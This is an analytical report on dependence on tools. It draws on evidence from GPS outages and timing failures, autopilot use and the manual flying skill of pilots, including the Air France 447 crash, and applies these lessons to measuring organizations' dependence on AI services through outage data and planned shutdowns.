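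Even a reliable correlation could arise because people who navigate badly use GPS more. Dahmani and Bohbot argue against this explanation, pointing out that heavy users rated their own sense of direction no lower than light users did. But the ratings were a poor guide to actual navigation. They were unrelated to performance in the second maze, and in the first maze people who rated themselves highly did worse with the new pairs. People who navigated badly without knowing it could still have used GPS more, perhaps because they kept getting lost.

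*GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* linked heavier GPS use in healthy older adults to a lower self-rated sense of direction, but not to worse performance on navigation tests. Low confidence in their sense of direction may therefore lead people to use GPS more. These older adults learned to find their way before GPS was common, so the result doesn't show that people who grow up with it develop the same ability.

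*How is GPS used?* reviews several recent studies in which people who relied more on GPS reported more anxiety about finding their way and were worse at learning the layout of new places. The paper considers lack of practice as one explanation, but establishing that would take a long randomized trial, as would establishing that chatbot users lose skills through lack of practice.

Short experiments give firmer evidence that people learn less about a route when GPS guides them. Dahmani and Bohbot describe an experiment by Ishikawa and colleagues in which people walked six routes using GPS, a map, or their memory of walking the route once with an experimenter. The GPS group was worse than the memory group at pointing back to the start and drawing the route, but the memory group had an advantage because it had walked each route twice.

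Burnett and Lee compared voice guidance with maps in a virtual neighborhood. According to *Smartphones and Cognition*, half of their drivers could study a map for as long as they liked, while the others saw it for 20 seconds and then followed spoken directions. The guided drivers learned less, but they also had less time to study the map.

If GPS fails, a driver who has followed its directions through a city for a year may get lost despite a good sense of direction, because the driver never learned the streets. The driver would probably recover within weeks by learning them. A programmer who has let a coding agent write most of a program could have the same problem during an outage, because even someone who can program has to learn how a particular program works.

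Questionnaires can't easily separate these cases. Dahmani and Bohbot's questionnaire has a reliance scale, which records how often people use GPS in various situations, and a dependence scale, which records whether they feel anxious or get lost without it. Over three years, the 13 returning drivers' reliance scores rose, but their dependence scores did not. Neither scale measures whether someone can reach an unfamiliar address on time without GPS.

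### Why phone networks and power grids need GPS for time

*An Evaluation of Dependencies of Critical Infrastructure Timing Systems* (Lombardi, 2021) examined three industries for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency.

| User | Why its clocks must agree | Accuracy needed | Likely effect of a long loss of GPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile phone networks | So that transmitters can share radio frequencies | About 1 to 10 microseconds | Networks could not keep operating |
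| Power grids | To locate faults and compare conditions across the grid | 0.1 microseconds to 2 milliseconds | More manual work, but power would probably keep flowing |
| Stock exchanges | To prove the order in which trades arrived | 50 milliseconds for automated trades in the US | Trading would continue, with less protection against fraud |

Such small clock errors matter for finding faults on power lines. A fault sends an electrical pulse along the line at nearly the speed of light, and clocks at both ends record when it arrives. The difference between the two times gives the fault's location. The pulse travels about 300 meters in a microsecond, and towers can be that far apart, so a clock error of more than a microsecond could send the repair crew to the wrong tower.

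Stock exchanges need accurate time mainly because regulators require it. If their clocks drifted apart, trading could continue, but nobody could prove that a broker had pushed a large order ahead of a small one. Investors might lose money without ever knowing the clocks had drifted.

Many systems can keep working for a while after losing GPS because they contain a backup clock, which engineers call holdover. In one test that Lombardi describes, a rubidium clock stayed accurate to one microsecond for about 73 hours, but was off by five microseconds after 110 hours. A cesium clock was still within 0.3 microseconds after about eight months, but cesium clocks are expensive and bulky, so few networks have them. With a rubidium clock, a network might work normally for three days without GPS and fail later in the week.

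### The timing error of January 2016

On 25 January 2016 the US Air Force retired its oldest GPS satellite, and a software fault on the ground sent the wrong time correction to other satellites. *GPS Receiver Impact from the UTC Offset (UTCO) Anomaly* (Kovach, Mendicki and colleagues) reports that 15 satellites broadcast the bad correction at some point over almost 14 hours. It made the time wrong by about 13 microseconds but did not affect positions. *The effects of the January 2016 UTC offset anomaly on GPS-controlled clocks* (Yao, Lombardi and colleagues, 2017) estimates that it affected many thousands of clocks.

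Many receivers avoided the error. The bad correction carried a reference date in May 2014, so a receiver that checked the date could reject it. Users everywhere could always receive a correct version from another satellite, but the receivers that failed did not check which version to use.

Curry (2016), in *SVN 23*, listed what happened to 11 customers of Chronos, a British company that supports timing equipment. One British mobile network, which had rubidium clocks and received time signals over its own network, was unharmed. A private network was safe because it had a cesium clock. A global telephone network received nearly 2,500 alarms, and about 40 of its units had to run on their internal clocks because they had no other source of time. Local switches at a small transport network that relied on GPS alone ran without any reference.

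In 2016, two mobile networks successfully fell back on time signals from another telephone company. But that company may also get its time from GPS. If so, a longer GPS failure could disable both the main source and the backup, just as a data center outage could disable both an AI service and its backup if they share the data center.

Customers noticed little. *An update on recent GPS timing issues* (Dagle, 2016) reports that American power companies got alarms about lost synchronization, but their operations were not significantly affected. The most visible failure was in British digital radio, where neighboring transmitters use the same frequency and interfere with each other if their timing differs. The BBC's *UK radio disturbance caused by satellite network bug* quotes a listener near Sheffield who could hardly receive BBC national stations indoors for two days.

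The GPS operators had no automatic alarm for this fault and learned of it from users. Chronos logged its first alarm at 00:21 UTC, but the US Coast Guard's Navigation Center did not report a problem until 07:49. GPS remained available but gave worse results, and its provider was slow to discover why, as with the decline in Claude Code's quality in 2026.

An older system, Loran, sends time and position signals from powerful transmitters on the ground. Curry's measurements show that the GPS error did not affect eLoran, a modernized version. But Divis (2016) points out in *GPS Glitch Caused Outages, Fueled Arguments for Backup* that the United States had shut down its Loran stations in 2010, and Europe had switched off most of its transmitters less than a month before the error. Lombardi found that Loran had few American users before the shutdown because GPS had replaced it so successfully.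 Loran thus seemed least worth keeping when reliance on GPS was greatest.

### How economists estimate the cost of a long outage

The 2016 error lasted less than a day and left positioning intact, so it can't show what a long, complete failure would cost. The American and British governments have commissioned estimates. A 2019 study for NIST by the research firm RTI International put the loss from a 30-day GPS outage at about $1 billion a day, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *DOC Study on Economic Benefits of GPS*. *The economic impact on the UK of a disruption to GNSS* (London Economics, 2023) estimates that seven days without any satellite navigation would cost £7.6 billion.

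Economists add up such figures sector by sector. A simplified version of the calculation is

total loss = Σ vᵢ × (1 − fᵢ) × max(0, T − hᵢ)

where vᵢ is what sector i would lose per day with no fallback, fᵢ is the share of that loss that other methods prevent, T is the length of the outage in days and hᵢ is how many days the sector's backup clocks last. Suppose that a sector would lose £100 million a day with no fallback. A seven-day outage would then cost it £700 million. If staff can prevent half the loss by working manually, the cost falls to £350 million. If backup clocks also keep everything normal for the first five days, it falls to £100 million, and if they last the full week, to nothing. The assumptions about fallback matter as much as the value of the service.

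Nobody has observed f or h for a whole country, so the economists asked experts. RTI's report, as published by NIST (2020), draws on nearly 200 of them and uses their qualitative opinions to describe how mobile networks would deteriorate over the 30 days. In a passage quoted in Trajectory's *A Vulnerable GPS*, RTI warns of a "large degree of uncertainty" because backup equipment varies and such an outage has never happened. London Economics interviewed more than 20 people and assumed that existing backups would work as planned. This assumption may be optimistic, since hospital staff often failed to follow their plans when computers went down.

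The two studies differ most on telecommunications. RTI put the American loss at $5.5 billion to $14.2 billion over 30 days, while London Economics counted no loss for British mobile networks over seven days. Both could be right if backup clocks last between one and four weeks. But London Economics did not examine mobile networks in detail for its 2023 report. It assumed they could withstand a seven-day outage because it had judged in an earlier study that they could withstand five days. The rubidium clock in Lombardi's example was already drifting on the fourth day.

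Multiplying the loss from a one-day outage can also overstate the loss from a longer one. London Economics estimated that a one-day outage would cost £1.4 billion. Seven times that is almost £10 billion, about 30 percent more than its estimate for a week-long outage.

London Economics estimates that satellite navigation benefits Britain by £13.6 billion a year, or about £260 million a week, and that losing it for a week would cost £7.6 billion, 29 times as much. The two figures have different baselines. The benefit is measured against a Britain that never adopted satellite navigation and developed other methods, while the loss is measured against today's Britain with the signal working. In the terms of the outage identity, the £7.6 billion drop consists of the £0.26 billion weekly gain from the tool and a £7.4 billion shortfall below the unaided baseline.

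Almost all of this shortfall could occur without people losing any skill. Ports now use automatic cranes that stop without the signal, and London Economics estimates the loss to ports at £1.3 billion. Ambulance services would take longer to find and reach callers. Organizations have rebuilt their work around the signal and no longer have the equipment or staff to work as they did before. The ratio of 29 is somewhat too high because the study counts the loss to ports but puts no value on the benefit to them. Excluding ports from the loss still gives a ratio of 24.

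Some later estimates come from companies with a financial stake in the results. NextNav (2024), which wants permission to build a ground-based backup for GPS, estimates that a 30-day GPS outage would cost up to $58.2 billion and that its system could prevent $31.9 billion of that loss.

### When aircraft lost the signal

Jamming, in which a transmitter drowns out weak satellite signals, causes real outages that can be used to check these models. London Economics' *Staying on Course* (2024) studied two large American airports where radio interference disrupted GPS in 2022. Denver was affected for 33 hours in January and Dallas Fort Worth for about 24 hours in October. Pilots who lost GPS switched to older ground-based radio aids. Although Dallas had to close a runway, neither airport had unusual numbers of delays, diversions or cancellations.

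The airport in Tartu, Estonia, had no ground equipment to guide planes without GPS. On 29 April 2024, Finnair suspended the airport's only international route because of GPS interference, which has been common in the region during the war in Ukraine. The airport began installing equipment that didn't need GPS, and Finnair expected to return on 2 June. Five weeks without these flights is a severe loss for one airport, while large airports with ground aids handled interference without measurable delays. Tartu's lack of a backup seems to explain most of the difference, though the interference there also lasted much longer.

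These cases support the British estimate that a week without satellite navigation would cost aviation only £4 million. They provide little evidence about the much larger estimates for roads and emergency services. Traffic and accident numbers stayed normal around Denver and Dallas, but drivers there had probably never lost GPS, since most pilots got it back once they landed.

The United States plans to remove many of its ground aids, the fallback that protected the two American airports. It plans to keep a minimum network so that no aircraft is more than 100 nautical miles from an airport that still has them. This might be enough if one airport loses GPS. In a wider failure, many aircraft would need the same few airports, much as users of several failed chatbots might all turn to the one that still works.

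### The US Navy relearns the stars

London Economics warns that many people could not go back to traditional navigation because they no longer have the equipment or the ability. In the late 1990s, the US Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation, which is finding a ship's position by measuring the angles of the sun and stars above the horizon. It brought the subject back in 2015, partly because of concern about cyberattacks on GPS.

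The revived instruction took only about three hours of class time, which can teach an officer how the method works but probably not how to use it reliably on a moving ship at night. Keeping the skill would require regular practice at sea, which takes time from other training. The Navy doesn't seem to have published how much time that practice takes or how accurately its officers now navigate by the stars.

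Celestial navigation is less accurate than GPS and useless under thick cloud, but it needs no signal that an enemy can jam. Receivers that also use the European, Russian or Chinese satellites are more convenient and would help if a software fault disabled only GPS, but one jammer can block all these systems because they use similar frequencies. A less capable fallback can therefore be more useful than a second modern one if it fails for different reasons.

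### How far the comparison with AI goes

An organization can depend on AI through a supplier such as Cursor, which uses other companies' models, and be as unaware of it as a radio listener is of depending on GPS time. A company that only asks its staff which chatbots they use would miss this dependence.

Cheap, convenient services also discourage people from keeping a fallback. *Report on Positioning, Navigation*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, says the low cost of GPS has held back its alternatives. London Economics' *Resilient Time Dissemination* found signs of a market failure in which a company that buys a backup clock pays its full cost while others get much of the benefit. A hospital or bank deciding whether to keep staff who can work without AI faces a similar choice, since patients and customers would bear much of the harm from an outage.

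But AI is much harder to replace with a backup of equal quality. GPS time is a single quantity, and a cesium clock can reproduce it almost perfectly for months. No device can store the answers a chatbot would have given to tomorrow's questions. The nearest equivalent is a model on the organization's own computers, which won't become less accurate as an outage continues but may do the work less well from the start. Engineers can state in microseconds how accurate a backup clock must be, but few organizations have defined how good an AI system's answers need to be.

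AI services fail far more often than GPS, so researchers can measure f, the share of a loss that people prevent by other means, instead of asking experts to guess it. In a three-hour outage, a company could record how much work its staff finished by hand or with a rival service. It would still have to estimate how long they could keep working that way.

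## Autopilots and pilots' manual flying skill

Airline pilots leave most of the flying to automation but must be able to take over at any moment. Examiners therefore regularly grade them in simulators with some of the automation turned off. Researchers use the same simulators to find out which skills have faded.

### What the automation does

An airliner's flight director calculates and displays the control movements that would keep the plane on its route. The autopilot makes those movements, and the autothrottle sets the engine power. A flight management computer stores the route, tracks the plane's position and moves on to each new leg. Another system warns the crew when an instrument or engine fails. Pilots can therefore fly by hand with a lot of help or very little. Following the flight director's cues is much easier than flying on "raw data", which means working out the right movements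 from the basic instruments.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Flightpath Management* (2022) reports that pilots usually fly by hand only during takeoff and landing. Automation is more precise and frees the crew for other work. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, explains that airlines require the autopilot above 29,000 feet, where planes may pass only 1,000 feet above one another. Busy airports were also adding satellite-guided arrival routes at the time, and these rely on automation.

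Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that some pilots avoid hand-flying because they fear that their airline's flight data monitoring will flag their deviations.

### Flying by hand and keeping track

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator. A copilot carried out the pilots' requests but had been told not to point out mistakes. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or went clearly off course.

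While descending toward the airport, the pilots missed 5 of 144 assignments with the autopilot on, 16 when flying by hand with the flight director and 13 when flying by hand on raw data. Casner and colleagues tested course, speed and altitude separately, found no significant differences and concluded that hand-flying skill was mostly intact. This is a fairly good result, given that only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practiced with all the automation off, but it holds better for staying on course than for speed. When the pilots had to abandon a landing and climb away, they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments in one of the two hand-flown conditions and two of 32 in the other.

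The pilots had more trouble keeping track of the flight. Without the flight management computer, they had to navigate by radio beacons, follow a printed chart and work out when to start each step. All but one could tune a beacon and fly to it. After that, four set the wrong course for the final approach, three descended below the minimum safe altitude on the chart, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error.

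The researchers also disabled the warning system and secretly introduced three instrument faults.

| Fault | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Identified the fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged behind | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator was wrong | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

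A plane stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot recovers by lowering the nose. Fourteen of the 16 pilots did this at the first stall warning, but half the pilots set off the warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times. Pilots who had practiced puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse the same few failures.

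Nobody had tested these pilots before they began using automation, so the study has no baseline for their unaided skill. All 16 said they had learned beacon navigation thoroughly, and none had practiced it recently, so their errors probably reflect some skill loss of unknown size. A real copilot would also have caught some of the mistakes.

Casner and colleagues think pilots lose these skills when they stop following what the computer is doing. When asked every couple of minutes, pilots said they were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20 percent of the time with the autopilot on and 7 percent of the time on raw data. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). This is consistent with years of inattention wearing down a skill, but some of the 16 pilots may simply have been less attentive that day.

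### How fast skills fade, and what preserves them

Casner and colleagues took their idea from a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained pilots to fly on instruments and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but their memory for procedures, mental arithmetic and awareness of the plane's position had become significantly worse. American rules reflect this difference. A pilot who hasn't flown for almost two years may still fly alone in good visibility, but the limit for flying on instruments is six months.

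Airline pilots fly constantly, so they lack practice only at particular tasks. In a 2010 study cited by Casner and colleagues, Ebbatson and colleagues linked pilots' handling of an airliner to how much they had recently flown by hand. They found rustiness more than outright failure.

In *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hörmann, 2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an approach by hand, following radio beams to the runway. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the beams than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying hours or time since flight school. Airlines don't assign pilots to long-haul routes at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But a lack of practice is a plausible cause, since long-haul pilots make few landings and have to share them with relief pilots.

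Casner and colleagues found no significant link between recent practice and hand-flying errors on the descent or approach. This is weak evidence against Haslbeck and Hörmann, because few of the 16 pilots practiced without automation. The two studies also measured different things, and a pilot can fly less smoothly than before without straying 300 feet from an altitude.

The choice of standard may also explain why Gillen's *Diminishing Skills?* (2010) reached a gloomier conclusion. Thirty airline pilots flew five basic maneuvers on raw data, and their average scores fell below the standard for an airline pilot's license. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General, the standard was 4 out of 5, and the averages ranged from 2.4 for holding patterns to 3.2 for takeoffs. Yet 80 percent of the pilots said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. They may have been following the flight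 director, which would have given them little practice on raw data, or they may have overestimated how much they flew by hand.

The newest of these simulator studies, *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), compared eight current pilots with eight who had not flown for six to 12 months and eight who had not flown for one to two years. On a simulated flight from Phoenix to Los Angeles, it found that knowledge of how the flight management computer and autopilot modes work together was especially prone to fade, so pilots can forget how to use the automation as well as how to fly without it. Basic knowledge of engines and flight controls lasted better. Pilots seemed more likely to lose the ability to gather information, combine it and make quick estimates than the ability to plan ahead or communicate.

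These findings are tentative because each group had only eight pilots, split between two types of aircraft. Time away also didn't explain all of the difficulties, since half of the 24 pilots, including current pilots, had trouble programming and checking a holding pattern.

Together, the studies suggest that a pilot who learned to handle a plane well needs only occasional practice to fly safely, but more to fly precisely. Keeping track of a flight and diagnosing faults need more frequent practice, and rehearsing a familiar fault may not prepare a pilot for an unfamiliar one. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots could practice these thinking skills on ordinary computer simulators, which are much cheaper than flying. Nobody has established how many hours of practice a month are enough.

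### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet. The captain had gone to rest about eight minutes earlier, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigators, the BEA, concludes that ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. The speed readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot and autothrust disconnected. The flight controls switched to a backup mode with fewer automatic protections, and the flight director's cues disappeared.

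| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The copilot in the right seat takes the controls and begins to raise the nose |
| 11 seconds | The other copilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 seconds | The speed on the left display is correct again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning begins to sound continuously, and the copilot keeps raising the nose |
| About 1 minute | All three speed displays agree |
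| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns, with the plane falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The plane hits the sea, killing all 228 people on board |

The plane had been cruising steadily, so keeping its nose angle and engine power roughly the same would probably have kept it flying safely through the minute of bad readings. Instead it climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled.

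The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds, then stopped because the measured speeds had become invalid, even though the plane was still stalled. When the copilot later lowered the nose, which was the right response, the speeds became valid and the warning started again. An already confused crew could easily have concluded from this that lowering the nose was a mistake.

BEA describes a chain of causes. The copilot's control inputs destabilized the plane, and neither copilot connected the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it. The crew then failed to recognize the approaching stall and never diagnosed the stall itself. Most of these are failures to understand the situation, and the 747 pilots had the most trouble with that kind of thinking. The first, though, is also poor hand-flying.

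This was a harsher withdrawal than switching off an autopilot. It was in effect a common-cause failure of the tool and its fallback, because the ice removed the automation and, at the same moment, some of the information the pilots needed to fly without it.

### Why one crash can't measure skill loss

Nobody had measured how well these three pilots could fly by hand before they spent years with automation, so there is no baseline for judging whether their skill declined. They may never have had the relevant skill. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that neither copilot had trained in flying the plane by hand at high altitude. It also says that neither had trained for questionable airspeed readings, but BEA's records list a simulator exercise on that for both, in December 2008 and February 2009. The crash is consistent with either of two explanations, that the copilots forgot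 this training within six months or that the simulator exercise was too unlike a sudden failure at night.

The three pilots had little recent practice at landing. In the previous six months, they had logged a combined 918 hours and made only 43 landings, or one for every 21 hours. But that would be normal for long-haul pilots, and most of them never crash. To estimate the effect of faded skill, researchers would have to compare this crew with crews who lost their airspeed readings and flew on safely. The BEA studied other cases of unreliable airspeed on the same family of aircraft, but a comparison would also need a measure of each crew's recent practice.

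Courts have disagreed about the causes of the AF447 crash. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that a French court acquitted both companies in 2023 because it found no certain link between their errors and the accident. In May 2026 an appeals court convicted them of involuntary manslaughter. According to Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash*, the appeals court held them "solely and entirely responsible" and cited the known risks of probe icing and inadequate pilot training. The ruling doesn't measure the pilots' skill, but if their training was inadequate, they may have lacked skills that nobody had taught them.

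### Weighing the accidents that automation prevents

Automation has to be judged by the crashes it prevents as well as those it contributes to. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), a safety alert to airlines, says automation has improved safety and made pilots' workload easier to manage. The DOT Office of Inspector General agrees. Neither says how many accidents automation has prevented, a number that would be hard to isolate because training, weather forecasting and engines improved over the same decades.

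The 747 experiment shows that the autopilot has at least an everyday benefit. On the descent, pilots missed about 3 percent of their assignments when using it and about 10 percent when flying by hand. Pilots were not reliably attentive before modern automation either. The inspector general cites a review of 37 airline accidents, mostly from the 1980s, which found that crews had failed to monitor the flight properly in 31.

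The balance can be written as

net accidents avoided = a − q × (r₁ − r₀)

where a is the number of accidents that automation prevents, q is how often it unexpectedly leaves pilots with a difficult task, and r₀ and r₁ are the chances of a crash each time with fresh and with faded skills. Suppose, purely for illustration, that in ten million flights automation prevents five crashes and leaves pilots with a difficult task 1,000 times. If faded skills raise the chance of a crash each time from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 500, they cause 1.5 extra crashes, and automation still prevents 3.5 on balance. Faded skills would cancel the whole benefit only if they added more than 1 crash in every 200 such events.

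On these figures, flying every route by hand would be a bad way to preserve skill. Keeping the automation and adding practice that restored the pilots' skills could prevent up to 1.5 more crashes, as long as the practice didn't cause accidents itself.

The formula leaves out crashes in which pilots misunderstand automation that is still working. In July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214 crashed short of the runway in San Francisco. American investigators found that the crew had misunderstood the automation and let the plane get too slow. More hand-flying might have helped them notice, but so might better knowledge of the system.

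### What regulators ask for and what they can see

The FAA issued its 2013 alert after an analysis of flight data found an increase in manual handling errors. The alert encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload was low, but didn't require them to. A binding rule later that year gave airlines until 2019 to add exercises to their simulator training. The exercises include recovering from a full stall, flying arrivals and departures by hand, and coping with the loss of reliable airspeed, the problem that began the Air France accident.

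The DOT Office of Inspector General found that the FAA couldn't tell how much pilots were flying by hand. Senior FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90 percent of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported the figure. Auditors visited nine randomly selected airlines. Only two had analyzed their data to see how much pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. None of the nine specified how long new pilots should spend on manual flying in the simulator.

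The FAA therefore had rules for testing manual flying but no measure of how often pilots did it. Pilots could also pass parts of the tests without showing much manual skill. One pilot who conducted evaluations on the FAA's behalf told the auditors that most pilots turned on the autopilot "as soon as they can" to avoid making a mistake while being graded.

The FAA's 2022 guidance goes further than the alert, though it is still only advice. The FAA recommends that airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand, at least occasionally for the entire departure and arrival, with different parts of the automation switched off. The guidance covers thinking skills as well as control of the plane. The FAA advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. That is sensible given the research so far, but without a quota, an airline can say it encourages practice while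 its pilots get very little.

### A test with a pass mark

Despite these gaps, aviation has a more developed system for testing what people can do without their tools than any other case in the evidence on dependence. This is partly because each pilot must maintain a personal license and a rating for each type of aircraft. One of the Air France copilots had flown the outward leg to Rio himself because he needed recent experience to keep his ratings. Failing a test also has consequences. When the captain didn't pass a test flight on the A330 in January 2007, Air France gave him more training and passed him a month later.

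Simulators make the tests safe and comparable. An examiner can give every pilot the same failure on the same approach, whereas the doctors in the colonoscopy studies examined different patients with and without AI. A simulator can also produce emergencies that most pilots will never face in flight.

The third feature is a defined minimum. An examiner can fail a pilot who strays too far from an altitude or doesn't recover from a stall, without knowing how good the pilot was ten years ago. This avoids the problem of the missing baseline, because safety depends on whether the pilot is good enough now. It would be much harder to agree on a minimum for people who use AI to write reports or software.

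Passing a proficiency check shows only that a pilot can do what the examiner tests. All three Air France pilots had completed a check in the six months before the crash. A 2013 NASA study cited by the inspector general found that pilots' responses to failures they had rehearsed in training may not carry over to less predictable conditions. The FAA's 2022 guidance criticizes well-known, repetitive exercises for the same reason and recommends adding unexpected ones. One example is a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out, without the flight director, autothrust or guidance from air traffic control.

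## Measuring dependence routinely as a risk indicator

Examiners regularly test airline pilots against a fixed standard to check that they can still fly without some of the automation. Nobody seems to run a similar check on people who work with AI. A useful indicator would have to separate reliance from dependence, give results that can be compared over time, and change before anyone comes to harm.

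The share of staff who use AI is easy to collect, but it measures only reliance. Suppose a call center answers 140 calls an hour with an AI assistant and 110 without it, and needs to answer at least 100. The staff rely on the assistant, but the center doesn't depend on it. Its fallback ratio, the number of calls it can answer without the assistant divided by the minimum it needs to answer, is 1.1. If the ratio was 1.3 two years ago and 1.2 last year, managers have a warning while callers are still getting through. The ratio also falls when the minimum rises, even if nobody has lost any skill. It is hard to measure how many calls the center can answer without the assistant.

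### Why ordinary days give little warning

Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, models how people could lose ability without anyone noticing. Each person in the model has cognitive capital, k, which is what they can do unaided, and cognitive debt, b, which is work they produced with AI and couldn't reproduce, check or correct themselves. On an ordinary day,

output = k × G(a, q)

where a is the share of demanding steps that the person hands to AI, q is the quality of the AI, and G is the factor by which AI multiplies output. In a stress state, which could be an outage, a confident error by the AI or a task beyond its ability,

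output = k × G(a, reduced q) − κ × z × b

where z is the severity of the stress and κ is the cost of each unit of debt. The debt lowers output only in the second equation.

Suppose a worker can do 10 tasks a day unaided, and AI raises this by 40 percent, to 14. Two years later, the worker can do only 8 unaided but hands more work to the AI, which now raises output by 75 percent. The worker still finishes 14 tasks, so a manager sees no change. In a complete outage, output would fall to 8 at best, and lower if the worker also had to repair unchecked work.

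Calm periods make this worse in the model because people judge the risk of failure by how often they have seen one, so each period without a failure lowers their estimate. Someone who starts at 30 percent and lowers the estimate by a tenth each period would put the risk at about 10 percent after ten calm periods. As people feel safer, they hand over more work, their debt grows relative to their ability, and the true risk of a crisis rises. Meng borrows this pattern from the economist Hyman Minsky, who argued that financial stability encourages people to borrow more, and that this borrowing eventually ends the stability.

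The model is theoretical, with simulations but no empirical data, and its results depend heavily on its assumptions. It assumes that debt compounds faster than ability fades and that people don't realize the debt is building up. Meng acknowledges that better-informed people wouldn't necessarily become complacent. AI services also fail often enough to remind users that short outages happen, though this may teach them little about a two-week outage.

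Even without these assumptions, an indicator of dependence has to include some observation of work without the tool, because output with the tool can't show what people would produce without it. The indicator should also record what people do afterwards, because in Meng's model, people under pressure to meet a target may respond to an AI failure by using more AI, which leaves them worse prepared for the next one.

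### Using outages that happen anyway

The easiest way to collect such observations is to join a standing registry of outages, such as the one Wu built, to an organization's own records of output. The organization has to correct these records for dilution and rebound before they show what happened to the people who lost the tool.

Suppose a company normally completes 1,000 tasks in three hours but completes 940 during an outage, a fall of 6 percent. Employees who use the failed service normally do 40 percent of the work, and the outage cut off half of them. Then

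fall among affected users = 6% ÷ (0.4 × 0.5) = 30%

Over the rest of the week, the company completes 24 more tasks than expected. The outage therefore delayed 24 of the 60 missing tasks and prevented the other 36. The affected users would normally have done 200 tasks in those three hours, so they permanently lost 18 percent of that work.

The correction assumes that the outage affected only the work of users who were cut off. It also magnifies errors, because dividing by 0.2 turns a margin of error of 4 percentage points into one of 20. A result above 100 percent means that an input is wrong or that something besides the outage reduced output. The share of users cut off is often the least reliable input, since providers rarely publish how many requests failed.

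The company also needs enough outages to distinguish a real fall from ordinary variation. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall at the usual 5 percent significance level, it needs roughly

n = (2.8 × s ÷ d)²

outages, where d is the fall it wants to detect and s is how far output in a three-hour window typically differs from output in comparable windows when nothing is wrong. The table shows the number needed to detect a 5 percent fall among affected users. In the last column those users do only a fifth of the recorded work, which shrinks the visible fall to 1 percent.

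| Typical variation (s) | Outages needed if the data cover only affected users | Outages needed if affected users do a fifth of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | 196 |
| 10% | 32 | 784 |
| 20% | 126 | 3,136 |

Wu's registry lists 303 Anthropic disruptions in 22 months. If they were spread evenly through the week, about three a month would begin during a 40-hour office week. At 10 percent variation, a company would need 32 outages, or about ten months of data, if it knew which employees had lost the tool, and 784 outages, or about 20 years of data, if it didn't. Both would take longer in practice, because many disruptions affect only some models or some users.

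Small changes are also easier to detect in something that happens often. Wu's estimate for new trading programs came from 650 days of data, and its interval ran from an 8 percent fall to a 51 percent fall. Detecting a 5 percent fall with the same method would take about 77 times as much data, or 137 years. Live arbitrage trades are far more common, and their interval was narrow enough that a 5 percent fall would have been detected about nine times in ten. A company should therefore prefer counting closed support tickets, for example, to counting product launches, while checking that staff aren't closing tickets without solving the problem.

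Rebounds are harder to measure than falls. When Wu looked at a recovery period as long as the outage, releases of trading programs ran at about twice their usual rate, but the uncertainty interval ranged from half to five times the usual rate. A company can count output over a longer period, such as a week, but this adds variation from hours that the outage didn't affect. It should choose the period in advance so that nobody can pick the one with the most convenient result.

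### Switching the tool off on purpose

Google has deliberately shut down one of its own services, Chubby, to stop its engineers from depending on it too much. Chubby helps programs on many machines agree on which of them may change shared data. Its worldwide version failed so rarely that engineers built other services that assumed it would always be available. When it did fail, products that customers used failed too. Google's engineers now set an availability target for Chubby, and if real failures haven't brought it down to that target in a given quarter, they take it offline themselves. This lets engineers find out soon after building a service if it can't cope without Chubby.

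Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of its handbook for engineers who keep services running, recommends ways to avoid over-dependence on a service, such as occasionally shutting it down and slowing or refusing some requests. If operators promise that a service will be available 99.95 percent of the time, it can be down for about 65 minutes in a 90-day quarter. If it has been down for only 10, they could take it offline for up to 55 more without breaking the promise.

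Chubby is a small real example of the complacency in Meng's model, since its reliability encouraged dependence on it. But chatbot services are already too unreliable for their providers to add planned outages. Claude's chat application, for example, was losing about 13 hours a quarter in early September 2026. It makes more sense for customers to run their own planned outages, switching off access for chosen teams at chosen times.

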